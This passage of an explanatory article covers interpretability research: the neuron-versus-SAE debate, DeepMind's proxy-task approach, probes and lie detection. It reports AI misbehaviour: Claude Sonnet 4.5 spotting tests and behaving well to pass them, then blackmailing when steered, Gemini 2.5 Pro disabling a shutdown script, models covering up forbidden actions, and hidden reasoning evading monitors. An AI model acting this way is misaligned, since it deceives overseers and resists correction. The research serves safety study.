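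In December 2025, the team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability. It judged that SAEs were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that the field had over-invested in them. The same month, it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release contains SAEs, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes. The team no longer treated better SAEs as its main research goal, but it still built them on a large scale for other people to use.

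### The case for reading neurons after all

Cammarata (2026), who had helped establish superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 that it was a misdiagnosis. He returned to InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which he and Olah had studied polysemantic neurons. Its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his argument, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

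Cammarata and Olah had also found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons do this, and that he knows of no second published example. He blames an outdated design and weak tools for how hard the network's last layers were to interpret. With later improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

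He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated features the most. This result matters for *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose network could not form broader categories because its features were unrelated by design.

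From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4%. He thinks much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons branching out from their original job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. If he is right, most neurons did not have the polysemanticity that SAEs were meant to resolve. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes Cammarata's essay as saying that SAEs had mostly found copies of existing neurons.

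Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at OpenAI called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists were less enthusiastic. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no significant change to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported that he thought Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely.

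Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, followed with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, but the descriptions also let a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

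Independent support came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

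Even if neurons were readable, there would still be a great many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but the number of neurons needed still rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, or tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

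Clean neurons would not eliminate superposition either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that it is probably absent from neurons, partly because the interference would be too great, but still expects something like it in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 36,864 neurons, each of which adds its own direction to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so those directions have to overlap even if every neuron has a single meaning. DeepMind's harmful-intent test used SAEs on the residual stream, so Goodfire's results for neurons do not explain why those SAEs did badly.

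In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap ran a similar practical test on individual neurons, using them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but, like the SAE latents in DeepMind's test, usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

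## What the research is for, how to do it and how to enter it

The March 2025 test of SAEs was part of a wider change in how Nanda thought researchers should measure progress. In 2023 he had told The Inside View that chasing benchmarks was "fundamentally the wrong mindset" for mechanistic interpretability. On 1 December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced the Google DeepMind team's turn to pragmatic interpretability in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where they called proxy tasks "essential for measuring progress".

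### From benchmarks to proxy tasks

A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that researchers choose because success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, which the team calls a North Star. The North Star usually concerns future models, so nobody can work on it directly. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success would really convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

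Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda also put first in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. In the simplest version, researchers take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one activation vector from the other. The difference *v* is a rough direction for "this is a test". They then replace each activation *x* with

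*x′* = *x* − α*v*

where α sets the strength of the change. Steering partly suppressed Sonnet's awareness of the tests, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

Here the North Star was to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task was to suppress that behaviour in a model that already showed it. SAEs did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. The Google DeepMind team admits that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would do better, because researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts.

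The 8% figure is uncertain because the steering vector might itself have carried something related to misalignment, and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests at all without making it resort to blackmail, so researchers cannot judge a vector only by what it removes from the model's output.

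Nanda's two positions on measurement differ less than his wording suggests. He and his colleagues warn that researchers who optimize too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a badly chosen test and still miss strategic deception.

His view of work without such tasks changed. In 2024 the team judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be before it became useful. In effect, the team was optimizing for a benchmark with no clear connection to its goals. It now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and learned little in the first six months.

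In July 2025, Nanda gave 80,000 Hours another reason: several explanations often fit the same experiment. He cited his own permutation paper and a well-known study in which David Bau's research group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit added a new fact strong enough to override the old one, but did not replace it. The edited model gave train directions to Rome, as it might if the old fact had been replaced, but it could also answer "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

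He preferred studies like the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a hidden goal into a language model, and several teams raced to find it. A team with an SAE won, and its New York member finished before its members on the Pacific coast had started work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if a technique can do this, he doesn't care whether its inventors missed some nuance. But the Google DeepMind team mentions a weakness of the test in a footnote. The players had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the goal, so some of the winning methods amounted to a sophisticated text search.

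### Probes and the limits of lie detection

In 2023 Nanda counted Collin Burns's method for finding a "truth" direction among the low-effort things worth trying. Two years later he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really simple, really boring and effective.

Much of the appeal of linear probes was their low cost. A company has to monitor a deployed model every time it runs, so, as Nanda pointed out, a monitor that doubled the cost of each Gemini run would double what Google spends on running the model. A linear probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

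Nanda had also learned from the SAE test why probes could withstand jailbreaks. A jailbroken model often still registers that a request is harmful, but that information no longer leads it to refuse. A probe can read the information directly. When Wiblin, the podcast's host, brought up the probe's near-perfect score, Nanda replied that people would probably be too impressed by it. The probe detects that the user wants something harmful, not that the model intends harm. Attackers had also had little chance to design jailbreaks against probes.

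Harmful requests are also much easier to label than lies. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples where they know the model was lying, but Nanda said they often can't tell. The model might have been honestly mistaken, or following a rule of thumb with no idea of what it was doing.

His team met this problem when it studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been told it would shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Labelling the original transcripts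 as scheming would therefore have produced mislabelled training data for a detector.

The Google DeepMind team lists lie detection as a possible proxy task but says there are good reasons to distrust it. The team refers readers to a separate position paper and adds that researchers could reasonably avoid the subject until they have better natural examples of deception.

By May 2025, Nanda had already given up on interpretability providing a guarantee. That month he published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, writing in a personal capacity. He argued that we can rarely be highly confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. For superintelligence, he saw three options: not building it, relying on weaker AI systems to find better safety methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and accepting the risk.

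Two months later he told 80,000 Hours that understanding most of a model would not be enough to rule out deception. The part researchers did not understand would have to be too small to contain it. But even a simple answer depends on many small influences. A model asked which sport Michael Jordan played may look up the fact, but it may also lean towards "basketball" because of the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport. Nanda compared a full account of a model to knowing that he was speaking 1% faster because he had slept half an hour less than usual.

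He is now much less hopeful about auditing than he was in 2023. He still thinks looking inside a model may be the right approach, but he no longer expects interpretability or any other method to show enough for anyone to be sure. He compared such a guarantee to a promise that a particular person will never betray you. He now sees "a high chance this is a medium big deal" and regards interpretability as one of several imperfect checks.

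### Theories of change

A theory of change is an account of how a piece of research would lead to a good outcome. In AI safety, the outcome is usually that things go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, where AGI means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Nanda told The Inside View in 2023 that theories of change were "really overrated".

He was still doubtful in July 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers love to ask exactly how something will lead to good outcomes, but that the future is hard to predict. He was most convinced by the argument that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing. But he also described some concrete uses, such as testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards and investigating incidents.

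By December the Google DeepMind team was telling researchers to begin every "focused" project with a theory of change, derive a North Star from it, and then choose a proxy task. One reason was that the team, though uncertain when AGI would arrive, thought two to five years likely enough to prioritize work that would pay off by then. It also argued that the approach would make sense even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and researchers move faster when they can tell whether a step has worked.

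The reversal is only partial, because the team also recommends "exploratory" projects, which need no theory of change at the start. Researchers choose a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as the computation behind a model's written reasoning, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. At the end, they look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually drop the project, and should extend the deadline at most once.

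The team's example is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, who studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the model it came from, token by token. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could continue fairly well. This suggested that the original model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. After forming this hypothesis, they found a proxy task to test it. They let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

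### Advice to newcomers

Venhoff and Arcuschin did this work through MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. Nanda was mentoring there in 2023, when he also directed newcomers to his getting-started guide and the coding exercises of the ARENA training programme. He encouraged them to choose work they enjoyed and to watch research being done. He had begun posting videos after he spent three hours recording himself on a laptop microphone as he talked through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they heard the recording.

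Nanda's most specific advice in the Inside View interview was that a researcher should be able to set a timer for five minutes and come up with several hypotheses about what a network might be doing, while assuming that all of them are probably wrong. He said that someone with no expectations will find it hard to notice a surprise, and that surprises are often the most productive part of research.

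Nanda described three ways of working. In the first, he assumed the answer was obvious and looked for confirmation. In the second, he worried that he was fooling himself and tried to disprove his own hypothesis. In the third, which he called gaining "surface area", he was confused, so he plotted things and followed his curiosity. He said the third had been the most productive for him.

The Google DeepMind team's December 2025 advice gives newcomers less freedom. The team often recommends that early-stage researchers pick a tentative proxy task, explore it for a few days and then reconsider, because pure exploration takes more judgment about which leads to follow. It suggests that those who go through several rounds without confirming anything interesting consider focused work, which it says will make them better at exploring later.

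Researchers should also spend a few days on simple methods, such as changing the prompt, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, before they build anything complicated. Simple methods suit people outside the large companies, who have less computing power. The team also thinks it is much easier to make a large contribution on reasoning models than on SAEs, which many people have already studied.

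The team still gives some of the 2023 advice. It wants researchers to hold several hypotheses and try to falsify them, and it agrees that people are often much more productive when they enjoy their work. But it warns that an intellectually satisfying result may be neither true nor important, and it wants researchers to drop a project if it never becomes more than interesting.

### The case for curiosity

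The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to this way of choosing projects in the comments on the Google DeepMind post. He thought reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo feared that work meant to make models safer might turn into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies.

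Nanda himself held much the same view in 2023. He thought theories of change were overrated, found he was most productive when following his curiosity without a set goal, and had entered the field partly because he found it fun and the structures inside networks pretty.

Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Also, Newton and Darwin are remembered because their curiosity led to discoveries, so their examples don't show how often curiosity fails to produce any.

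*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a related case at a workshop that month. Venetian glassmakers made spectacles, which were enormously useful, but Galileo pointed his lenses at the sky for no practical reason and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, because for the first time people have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. A reader objected that Galileo was not just idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised example supports curiosity about an important question, which is closer to the DeepMind team's "exploratory" projects.

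The team had anticipated the objection in an appendix and conceded that it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs, but agreed that some people should do it. Their claim was about what the next researcher to join should do. They expected curiosity-driven work to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. They also thought it was harder to tell which ideas were great than to persevere with them, and that a deadline forces people to decide.

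The best evidence for Ngo's side comes from the Google DeepMind team's main example. Lindsey's group began the Sonnet 4.5 work by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. They did not start from a proxy task. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The team thinks his group can work this way because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which still have a lot to discover. If so, the team's rules are a safeguard for people without those advantages, and may not describe how the best discoveries happen.

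### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalize from their training.

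The DeepMind team had attributed its own change partly to disappointment with ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey emphasizes how much safety work now needs interpretability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what led it to act.

Another reason is that researchers may be losing the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nanda worried about this in 2025. Wiblin quotes him marvelling at how convenient it was to read a model's thoughts but calling the situation "very fragile". His team had solved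 the Gemini shutdown case almost entirely by reading the chain of thought. If models reason less in writing, that method will work less often, and researchers will need the activations more.

Anthropic already has one method aimed at unspoken reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they used this to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these cases with other methods, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. They also tried the technique on a kind of task Nanda now favours, investigating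 a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents that used the technique did better than those with the baseline tools.
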